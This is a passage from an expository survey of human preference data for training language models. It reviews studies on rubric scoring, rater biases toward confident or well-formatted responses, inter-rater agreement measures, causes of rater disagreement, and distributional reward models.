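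The model trained with all-or-nothing scoring did best, meeting every requirement for 58.1% of prompts on average, compared with 53.6% for partial credit and 51.4% before this training. This is weaker evidence for thresholds than it seems, because the test used the same scoring as the all-or-nothing training. Partial credit did better in one of the three categories, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, by 64.4% to 56.4%. The researchers report an average of 55.7% for a mixture of the two methods, but its scores in the three categories average 52.8%, so it is unclear whether mixing them helped.

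*Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) treats all-or-nothing scores and the share of requirements met as complementary measures, each with its own problems as a training reward. A compromise is to group related requirements, give credit for a group only if the response meets every requirement in it, and add up the credit. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a version of this method that also withheld credit for specified failures, such as delaying urgent care, raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the model's score of 54.1 before training.

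Having the AI judge consider the whole list at once, instead of adding up separate verdicts, recovered nearly 40% of the loss. This somewhat supports guidelines that ask for an overall judgement instead of a sum, although people may not combine criteria the way an AI judge does.

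## What do raters' choices reward in practice?

Researchers can learn what raters value in practice by testing which qualities predict their scores, asking them for their reasons, or searching thousands of past choices for patterns. Raters do reward many of the qualities that guidelines tell them to value, but they can miss most of the factual errors in a response, especially if the writing sounds confident.

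### Which faults lower a score?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how well a single quality score reflects the faults in a text. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some generated by four language models and others already written by people. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text had any of ten faults. A separate group scored its overall quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The second group never saw the list of faults, so the list could not influence their scores.

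The ten faults were harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting like a person, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring format requirements, irrelevant material, factual errors, misrepresenting the request and self-contradiction. Omissions are not on the list, so the study can't show how much raters penalize a missing fact.

The researchers used a regression to estimate how much each fault lowered the overall score:

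predicted score = b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here b is the expected score of a text with no faults. Each e is 1 if the first group marked that fault and 0 if not. Each w is the expected drop in score when that fault is present and the other nine stay the same. The researchers used Lasso, a type of regression that sets a weight to exactly zero unless the fault improves the predictions enough.

Six of the ten faults had a weight above zero. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much smaller ones. The four faults with no weight were also the rarest, so their lack of weight doesn't mean that raters tolerate them. For example, very few texts were harmful, so there was almost no data for estimating the weight of harmfulness.

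The small weight for factual errors is harder to interpret. Raters may not mind errors much, or they may not notice them, since errors are harder to spot than refusals. The instructions told the first group to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Its members earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so a typical check took less than three minutes. If this group missed many errors, the regression treated many faulty texts as correct, which would make errors seem to matter less than they do.

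The regression also can't prove that a fault caused a low score, because the texts differ in many ways besides the ten faults. Suppose one model writes dull responses and also refuses often. Raters may mark it down for being dull, but the regression doesn't include dullness, so it could attribute some of the lower score to refusals.

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters scored it below the other response more than 97% of the time. They correctly marked these mismatched responses as less relevant, but they were also more likely to mark them as factually wrong and self-contradictory. The instructions said that a correct but irrelevant response should pass on factuality, so an accurate paragraph about the Eiffel Tower should pass even under a question about Big Ben.

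This looks like a halo effect, in which a general impression of something influences judgements of its separate qualities. The researchers suspect that raters quickly decide a response is bad and then expect it to contain errors. If so, one person's scores on several criteria may all partly reflect the same first impression.

### Do raters trust a confident tone?

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models instructions about style that raters could not see. One told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, and another told it to sound authoritative and persuasive. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked faults as before, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of responses that each group marked as factually wrong:

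| Instruction about tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked too few errors in every type of response. The gap was widest for confident responses, where researchers marked errors at 11 times the crowdworkers' rate, compared with less than twice their rate for cautious responses. Cautious responses contained errors less often than responses written without an instruction, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but crowdworkers marked more errors in them. Crowdworkers also missed more cases where confident responses misrepresented the request. Complex language did not clearly affect how many factual errors crowdworkers marked.

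The researchers knew what they were testing when they marked the responses, so their marks are an imperfect standard. Their sample also had only about 60 responses for each of the five conditions. These limits make the exact rates uncertain, but a gap as large as 24.6% to 2.2% is unlikely to be due to chance.

Confident responses also got higher scores. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, and complexity had a correlation of 0.53. A third group of raters had judged assertiveness and complexity, so one person's general impression could not have produced both scores. There are still at least three possible explanations:

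- A confident tone makes raters think a response is better.
- Better responses sound more confident to readers.
- Something else affects both, such as how much the response has to say.

The instructions about tone help separate these explanations, because the researchers changed the tone on purpose. Cautious responses got the lowest scores, which fits the first explanation. But the instructions also changed the content. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model that was told to be cautious said it didn't know much about it and explained how ordinary gin is made, which is a worse answer in any tone. A cleaner test would give raters two responses with the same facts, one written confidently and the other with hedges.

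In their September 2023 paper, Hosking and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that Meta's RLHF training may have increased Llama 2 13B Chat's assertiveness more than its quality. At a given level of quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive than the other models, while Cohere's commercial model, Command 52B, sounded less assertive. This comparison is weak evidence because the models differed in many other ways. A later section covers the effects of training more directly.

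### Scores for separate qualities

For *HelpSteer2* and the original HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues report how closely the scores for four qualities were correlated with helpfulness, the overall rating:

| Quality | Original HelpSteer | *HelpSteer2* |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Coherence became a weaker predictor of helpfulness in *HelpSteer2*, probably because stronger models wrote the responses. Their average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4. When nearly every response is coherent, coherence can't explain much of why some are more helpful than others. Raters may still care about coherence just as much, because the correlation depends on the responses as well as the raters.

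Squaring each correlation gives the proportion of variation that a quality's score shares with the overall rating, which is 89% for correctness and 25% for coherence. These add up to more than 100%, so the qualities must overlap, and the figures can't be read as separate shares of the overall rating. For example, a response that contradicts itself may lose points for both correctness and coherence.

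Correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness in *HelpSteer2*, but factual errors had only a small weight in Hosking and colleagues' regression. These results may differ partly because the two studies measured different things. The correctness scale in *HelpSteer2* also covers completeness. The same people scored correctness and helpfulness, so a halo effect could have pulled the two scores together. Wang and colleagues also discarded about half of all ratings during quality control, so the remaining raters may have caught more errors.

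Giving raters a list of criteria may also change what they value. In Hosking and colleagues' study, some crowdworkers checked each text for a list of faults and then gave it an overall score. Their scores were more closely related to almost every fault than the scores of people who had never seen the list. Hosking and colleagues conclude that the list primed the crowdworkers to care about those faults. This is plausible, but the difference could also arise because the same people marked the faults and gave the scores. Someone who spots an error will both mark it and lower the score, while a person in the other group may never notice it. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing people the list without asking them to mark anything.

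### Reasons that raters give

Wang and colleagues found that about half of the raters' written reasons in *HelpSteer3-Preference* mention correctness, about half mention coherence, and nearly a third mention verbosity.

Verbosity comes up often here, although it had almost no correlation with helpfulness in *HelpSteer2*. Both results could be true of the same raters, because the count of mentions includes praise for both brevity and detail.

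Reasons written after a choice are weak evidence of what caused it. People can report what they noticed, but they can't directly observe why one response appealed to them more. A rater who trusts a response because it sounds confident will probably call it "more accurate". Anyone tallying the reasons would count that choice under correctness, although tone made the difference. For this reason, Hosking and colleagues doubt that asking raters to explain themselves can fully reveal their biases.

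The guidelines also influence the reasons raters give. Raters who have just read definitions of correctness and coherence can easily reuse those terms, and they know reviewers will check whether the reason supports the choice. Few would admit to preferring a response for its nicer layout. The counts are better evidence of what raters consider a good reason than of how much each quality affects their choices.

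### Recovering criteria from the choices

Another approach is to have a language model explain the choices. Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, gave GPT-4o 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena and had it list likely reasons for each one. This produced 4,469 differently worded preferences. GPT-4o sorted these into 230 groups, and the researchers kept the 21 that appeared in at least 1% of the votes. The most common were:

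| Preference | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 48% |
| Thoroughness | 39% |
| Accuracy | 29% |
| Conciseness | 15% |
| Relevance | 15% |
| Engagement | 11% |

Most votes have more than one reason, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The shares also vary by topic. Humour and engagement are rarely reasons for votes on conversations about computing, but they are reasons more often when the topic is the arts.

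More than 89% of the 4,469 preferences fall into 21 categories. The researchers conclude that these categories capture more than 89% of the variation in people's preferences, but the figure measures how well the categories summarise GPT-4o's answers, not how well they predict votes. GPT-4o was also told which response had won, so it could have given a sensible reason for a vote that someone cast at random.

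To check GPT-4o's reasons for raters' choices, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of responses, told them which had won and had them pick likely reasons from a list. The participants picked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. But they hadn't cast the original votes, so their answers show only that the reasons are plausible.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, used a method that doesn't require anyone to guess why a response won. It has four steps:

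1. Turn each response into a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one list from the other to represent how the two responses differ.
2. Train a small neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each difference using only about four of 32 features.
3. Have a language model look at pairs where a feature is strong and describe it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description on new pairs.
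4. Test whether the feature predicts which response raters chose.

The first three steps don't use the raters' choices. The last uses a formula much like the one for style control on Chatbot Arena:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more strongly the feature appears in A than in B, and β is the feature's weight. As before, ℓ is the difference in word counts, and γ is the weight given to length. The constant α accounts for a general tendency to choose the first or second response.

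The researchers applied this method to seven datasets. These are some of the results, with the average change in a response's chance of winning in percentage points:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| Anthropic's 2022 data | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
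| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |

The results for uncertainty partly support Hosking and colleagues' finding about tone. The raters in Anthropic's data disliked uncertain answers, and Reddit users liked definitive ones. But in PRISM, where researchers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, definitive opinions made a response less likely to win. Raters seem to prefer practical advice that is confident and answers to moral questions that are balanced.

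Raters' tendency to penalize uncertainty could conflict with guidelines to reward a clarifying question when a prompt is unclear, but these figures don't measure whether the questions were necessary. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on such choices may learn to avoid expressing uncertainty even when it should.

Refusals counted against responses on Chatbot Arena, as they did in Hosking and colleagues' regression. But that regression included only refusals of reasonable requests. In the Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one response often rightly refused a toxic request while the other complied, and voters usually chose the one that complied. In Anthropic's data, responses that went along with violent or illegal requests were 14 points less likely to win. Training one model on both datasets would therefore give it conflicting signals.

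Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the Chatbot Arena votes and tested it on safety questions, where it picked the right response 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. After they reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, accuracy rose to 46.2%.

A feature's name can also mislead. In Community Alignment, the dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The raters were probably penalising a digression, because when Movva and colleagues read examples, they found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or on the left. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic itself, and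 mark down a response about sustainability even when the user has asked about it.

Some Community Alignment raters wrote reasons for their choices, so the researchers could compare stated criteria with recovered ones. The rater's reason matched at least one feature present in the pair in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from those not present. Written reasons are therefore informative, but about two in five matched none of the features present. Even a match shows only that the rater mentioned a real difference between the responses, which may not have decided the choice.

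The method has two limits. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, partly because the lists of numbers in the first step are unlikely to represent whether an answer is right. The results therefore can't show how much raters value correctness. They are also correlations, as the researchers acknowledge, so headings and lists may not themselves cause responses to win votes on Chatbot Arena.

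The features also leave much unexplained. They averaged 0.67 at predicting raters' choices, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model trained on the full text scored 0.77, so raters must also respond to things not captured by the features.

### How raters read

A rater can't reward or penalise something they haven't read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, with three people judging each pair. The text stayed blurred except around the mouse pointer, so the pointer's movements showed which words each person read and for how long.

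People often decided before they finished reading. They rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected. The position of a fault or a useful detail therefore affects how much it counts. If response A put the builder's name after its paragraph on world fairs, some raters would never see it and might think the answer was incomplete. A false statement in the last sentence could also go unnoticed.

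It is unclear whether skipping text changes which response raters choose. They may stop reading a response because they have already found a serious fault, which would be reasonable, or they may reject it partly because they missed what came later. Raters who agreed had read about the same share of the text as those who disagreed, so there is no sign that skipping alone makes judgements less reliable, although two raters who both skip the ending can agree and both be wrong.

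People reread something in 54% of cases. They returned to the response they eventually chose in 38% of cases, to the rejected one in 25% and to the prompt in 26%. Those who reread anything usually reread the response they chose last, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check on their choice. If so, raters put more effort into confirming that their choice is good than into making sure the other response is worse. They also seldom returned to the prompt, where they would need to look to find an omission.

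Raters who agreed with each other re-read more often. Those who disagreed read more slowly and switched between the two responses more often, probably because they found the choice difficult.

The blurred text is the main weakness of this evidence. Several people in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down, and anyone who finds reading tiresome has more reason to stop early. Raters who can see the whole page may skip less, or may skim in ways that a mouse pointer can't capture. The participants also earned only $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs, so the results may not apply to well-paid specialists.

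### Do ratings always express a preference?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect a real preference, whereas everything so far assumes that raters have preferences to discover. They draw on a long line of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They seemed to have no opinion, but answered anyway. Later research found that people often form a preference only when asked, using whatever comes to mind.

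Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of both in ratings of language models. In PRISM, they compared scores the same person gave to very similar prompts. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 pairs, or about 20%. But only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical responses. In the others, the rater may have thought one response was better.

After also requiring that the same model had written both responses, the researchers had 44 cases in which a person had scored exactly the same exchange differently. They sorted these by their likely cause:

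| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25 | The reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

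The greeting is a convincing example, since it is hard to imagine a view of "Hi there!" that would produce all three scores. But the researchers chose these cases because the scores differed, and they don't report how many identical exchanges got similar scores. So the 44 cases show that such ratings exist, but not how common they are. To sort the cases, the researchers also had to guess what the raters were thinking.

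The researchers' other test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words. A rater's scores for the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated one version of a request about bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the other 0. Such large differences are hard to justify, but the test had only three pairs, and a small change in wording can suggest a different intention. The raters were also judging prompts, not responses.

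Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistent raters bias the results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and the researchers report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their measure compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. This is questionable because someone who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones on the same theme would look inconsistent. Filtering may therefore remove careful distinctions rather than bad judgements, and the researchers haven't tested whether it produces better reward models.

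Unstable scores are also less of a problem when developers use comparisons. A person who scores everything lower on a bad day may still choose the same response from each pair. The Bradley-Terry formula allows for some wavering, since choosing A over B 75% of the time counts as a weak preference for A, and enough random choices should leave the two scores nearly equal. However, if a rater with no real preference consistently follows something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses or a confident tone, the reward model will learn to reward it.

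Few preference datasets can show whether raters would repeat their choices, because the same person rarely judges the same pair twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. Swapping the order of the two responses in the repeated pair would also show whether the rater was choosing a response or a position on the screen.

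## How far do raters agree, and why do they differ?

Even trained raters often disagree about which of two responses is better. For *WebGPT*, Nakano and colleagues judged about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every rater. Two raters agreed 73% of the time, and a rater and a researcher agreed 74% of the time. If one person chose a tie and the other chose a winner, the researchers counted it as half an agreement.

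### Measuring agreement

The 73% is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two people give the same judgement. It sounds better than it is, because two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. With 73% observed and 50% expected:

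κ = (0.73 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

The raters therefore achieved a little under half of the possible improvement over chance. This is approximate for *WebGPT*, because ties slightly raise chance agreement. If everyone marked a fifth of pairs as ties, chance agreement would be 52% and kappa would be 0.44.

Agreement corrected for chance was low for the omission labels in *PrivacyAlign* partly because most items got the same answer. The effect is more extreme in *PairPref* (2026), a test of when a model should use what it remembers about a user. Two people checked 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all of them and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. But anyone who accepted every pair would agree with the second person that often, so agreement corrected for chance (kappa) is 0. One rejection is too few to show whether the two would recognise the same faults.

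Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance. For a yes-or-no question, the estimate is:

p_e = 2π(1 − π)

Here π is the average share of "yes" answers. The estimate of chance agreement never exceeds 50%, and it shrinks as the answers become more one-sided. For the 200 pairs in *PairPref* it is about 0.5%, which gives an AC1 of 0.99. Kappa and AC1 also differ on less extreme data. In *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, one pair of raters diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for the same judgements. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* therefore warns against comparing the two measures, or applying kappa's usual labels, such as "moderate", to AC1.

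Both measures treat every disagreement alike, which makes little sense on a scale. Quadratic weighting counts a disagreement by the square of its size:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared gap between raters ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

On a scale from 0 to 4, two raters who give 0 and 4 add 16 times as much disagreement as two who give 0 and 1. This weighting suits scores for single responses but is less suitable for preferences, because it takes no special account of which response won. On a scale from −3 to 3, slight preferences for opposite responses (−1 and 1) are as far apart as a slight and a strong preference for the same response (1 and 3), but only the first disagreement changes which response goes into the dataset as "chosen".

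### Published figures

For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual ratings behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their kappas appear below with figures from other projects. All the kappas use quadratic weighting.

| Data | What raters judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WebGPT* | Which answer is better, with ties | Raw | 73% |
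| MultiPref | Which response is better and by how much, with ties | Kappa | 0.268 |
| *HelpSteer2*, all ratings kept | Gap between the helpfulness scores of two responses | Kappa | 0.389 |
| *HelpSteer2-Preference*, before filtering | Preference from −3 to 3 | Kappa | 0.489 |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, after filtering | Preference from −3 to 3 | Kappa | 0.890 |
| Hosking and colleagues | Whether a response has a factual error | AC1 | 0.64 |
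| Hosking and colleagues | Whether a response refuses a reasonable request | AC1 | 0.94 |

This table does not rank the raters by how careful they were. The *HelpSteer2* figures alone range from 0.389 to 0.878, depending on whether the researchers compared scores or stated preferences, and on whether they had removed ratings that disagreed. The 0.890 for *HelpSteer3-Preference* also comes from filtered data. Wang and colleagues credit careful recruitment and quality control as well as filtering, but without a figure from before the filtering, readers can't tell how much each contributed.

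In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, kappa was between 0.894 and 0.897 for general, scientific and programming prompts, and 0.857 for prompts in languages other than English. The raters for those languages came from a different company and more often preferred one response only slightly. When ratings are close together, they would differ less by chance, so the same amount of disagreement lowers kappa more. These raters may therefore have been just as consistent as the others.

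The two AC1 figures are easier to compare because Hosking and colleagues produced both. The gap between them fits the earlier point that factual errors are harder to spot than refusals.

Agreement also varies between qualities. After filtering, kappa in *HelpSteer2* was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity, and 0.43 for both coherence and complexity. Verbosity, coherence and complexity scores varied less than correctness scores, which by itself lowers kappa. But raters still differed considerably over how wordy a response was, even after Wang and colleagues had clarified the guidelines and removed unreliable raters.

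### Where disagreements come from

Zhang and colleagues studied the causes of such disagreements in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In MultiPref, four raters had judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters had scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. The researchers treated a one-point gap between a rater's two HelpSteer2 scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

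They then selected pairs on which raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had a significant preference. For example, a pair with three slight preferences for one response and a significant preference for the other would qualify, but a pair with two slight preferences for each would not. By this definition, raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it.

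To classify the causes, the researchers read 100 of these pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each. They could assign a pair several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | *HelpSteer2* |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
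| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Both answers are sensible, and no fact makes one better than the other. Some raters therefore prefer shorter answers, despite the average preference for length described earlier.

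Raters can disagree because a prompt is underspecified, meaning it can be read in more than one way. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described itself as a robust database server, while the other printed the server's command prompt and waited for input. A rater who expected a description and one who expected a simulation would choose differently, and neither would be mistaken.

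Refusals caused far more disagreement in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Raters disagreed about whether and how models should refuse. For example, when a user asked why Latinos are privileged, one response discussed how any group can have privilege and face oppression, and the other corrected the premise.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual tastes rather than their mistakes, with more than 75% influenced by matters such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt. The examples make this believable, but the method can't fully establish it. The category for errors covers faults in the responses, which raters may miss or weigh differently, but no category covers a rater who misread the prompt or clicked without thinking. The researchers also inferred the causes from the texts without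 asking the raters. Most pairs of responses differ in length or layout, so a reader looking for a reason for the disagreement will usually find one there. Checking pairs where the raters agreed would have shown how often the same differences occur without disagreement.

The percentages are rough because there were so few cases and the researchers' own labels had a kappa of only 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. But verbosity leads by enough in both datasets that it is fairly safe to call it important.

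### Why reward models still pick a side

Developers usually combine several raters' judgements by majority vote before training a reward model. A 3–1 vote then produces the same label as a 4–0 vote, so training widens the gap between the two responses' scores equally in both cases.

Zhang and colleagues tested the consequences on pairs that their reward models had not seen. A model trained to predict combined helpfulness scores gave these average gaps between the two responses:

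| Raters' judgements | Average gap in predicted score |
|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Mostly chose a tie | 0.86 |
| Diverged | 1.22 |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The model favoured one response more clearly when raters were sharply divided than when they saw little difference. Training a language model on these scores would push it strongly towards one side's taste.

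Keeping every rating as a separate training example made reward models less decisive on all pairs, even those where raters agreed, and did not help them recognise disputed pairs. It should help in theory, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a 3–1 split fits best with a modest gap of 1.1 between the scores, and a 2–2 split with no gap. A likely reason it did not is that a reward model gives weight to whatever features usually win, such as length, even on pairs where raters would split.

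A single score per response also leaves no way to record a dispute. Two responses that everyone finds equally good and two that divide raters evenly would both get equal scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained distributional reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response. One version predicts an average, μ, and a standard deviation, s, which represents how much raters' opinions of the response vary. The difference between two responses then has:

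average = μ_A − μ_B

variance = s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B

The last term is included because a rater who likes one of two similar responses will probably like the other. The researchers set ρ higher during training when more raters had called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the predictions until the probability of each label matches the share of raters who chose it.

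Suppose two responses have the same average score. If the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If it is 2, the model predicts 20% ties and 45% significant preferences, split evenly between the two responses. An ordinary reward model would give a gap of zero in both cases.

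For *HelpSteer2*, the researchers also trained a version that predicts how many raters would give each of the five scores. It treats a response as divisive if both the lowest and the highest score are likely.

To test the models, the researchers measured how often each one ranked a pair with significant preferences on both sides as more disputed than a pair on which raters agreed. Guessing would score 0.5:

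| Reward model | MultiPref | *HelpSteer2* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | 0.40–0.49 | 0.48–0.49 |
| Average and standard deviation | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score | Not tested | 0.648 |

The version with an average and a standard deviation picked raters' preferred responses about as accurately as the ordinary models did. But a score of 0.648 still means ranking the wrong pair as more disputed about a third of the time. That may be enough to find pairs for a person to review, but it is hardly enough to remove pairs automatically.

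The researchers tried the first of these uses on WildBench, a test in which a model judge scores responses to real users' prompts. On 21 of the 50 prompts that their model rated most divisive, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the response that complied. When a model asked for clarification of an underspecified prompt, it lost in five of six cases. A developer who had taught a model to ask for clarification would see its score fall, although people disagree about whether asking is better than answering directly.

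### Noise to reduce or differences to keep?

Researchers differ on how to handle disagreement between raters. Some think each pair of responses has a right answer for the purpose at hand and raters who miss it add noise, so developers should write clearer rules, train raters better and filter the results. Others think people want different things from a response, and a dataset should keep those differences.

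Better instructions can reduce some disagreement, so differences in taste don't explain all of it. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models on prompts with images, the researchers revised their instructions over several pilot rounds. The share of responses on which all three raters agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. Röttger and colleagues found that detailed prescriptive guidelines had a similar effect.

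*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's 2022 data are noise, compared with 3.6% in the original HelpSteer. It describes the noise as worst on complex or ambiguous prompts. Careful people would also disagree most on these prompts, so an estimate like this probably counts some genuine disagreements as errors.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, developed the noise view into a training method. They assume that every pair has a true preference, which may be a tie, and estimate it in repeated steps:

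1. Guess the true preference for each pair from the raters' votes.
2. Estimate how reliable each rater is by comparing their votes with those guesses.
3. Revise the guesses, giving reliable raters more weight, and repeat until the estimates settle.

Tied pairs aren't used in training, and the others get more weight when reliable raters agree. If five equally reliable raters split 3–2, the pair gets about 58% of the weight it would get if they all agreed.

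The method more than doubled the share of ties, from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in *HelpSteer2*. Models trained on the resulting data usually did better. With MultiPref, a small Llama 3 model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%, but a small Qwen model's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

These gains are weaker support for the noise view than they seem. Under this method, even a careful rater would look unreliable if they consistently preferred short answers when most people preferred long ones. Model judges also decided who won on the benchmarks, and Zhang and colleagues found that such judges pick a winner about as often when raters disagree about a pair as when they agree. A method that strengthens majority taste could therefore score well without removing any mistakes. For *HelpSteer2*, the researchers didn't know who had given each rating,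 so they treated each position in the list of ratings as a single rater. About 1,000 people had filled those six positions.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues for preserving differences between raters. Raters can disagree because a text is ambiguous, because they read it differently or because their values conflict, so combining their votes determines which of several acceptable interpretations the model can learn from. The paper adds that methods meant to respect diversity can have the same effect if they ultimately select one target response.

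Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested this experimentally. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, and then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways. These were the average changes in toxicity, as scored by GPT-4o-mini:

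| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. The result for full agreement is weak evidence, because raters gave differing scores to about 85% of responses and removing those leaves little data. Keeping every rating also provides about three times as many training examples as a majority vote. Comparing averages with the majority vote is fairer, because both provide one example per response, and averages still did much better. But averaging also hides disagreement, since scores of 1 and 5 have the same average as two scores of 3. The benefit may therefore come more from recording how strongly people felt than from preserving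 minority views.

The study's better evidence for real differences between raters is that ratings differed between groups, which random carelessness would not cause. Men rated the same responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than models trained on men's. Yet agreement on toxicity was only 0.38 within each sex, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. Most of the disagreement was between people of the same sex, so a dataset with the right mix of men and women would still contain nearly all of it.

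Keeping differences need not require many ratings for every pair. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained model judges to predict the share of raters who would prefer response B. Their reward for a prediction p was:

1 − (p − y)²

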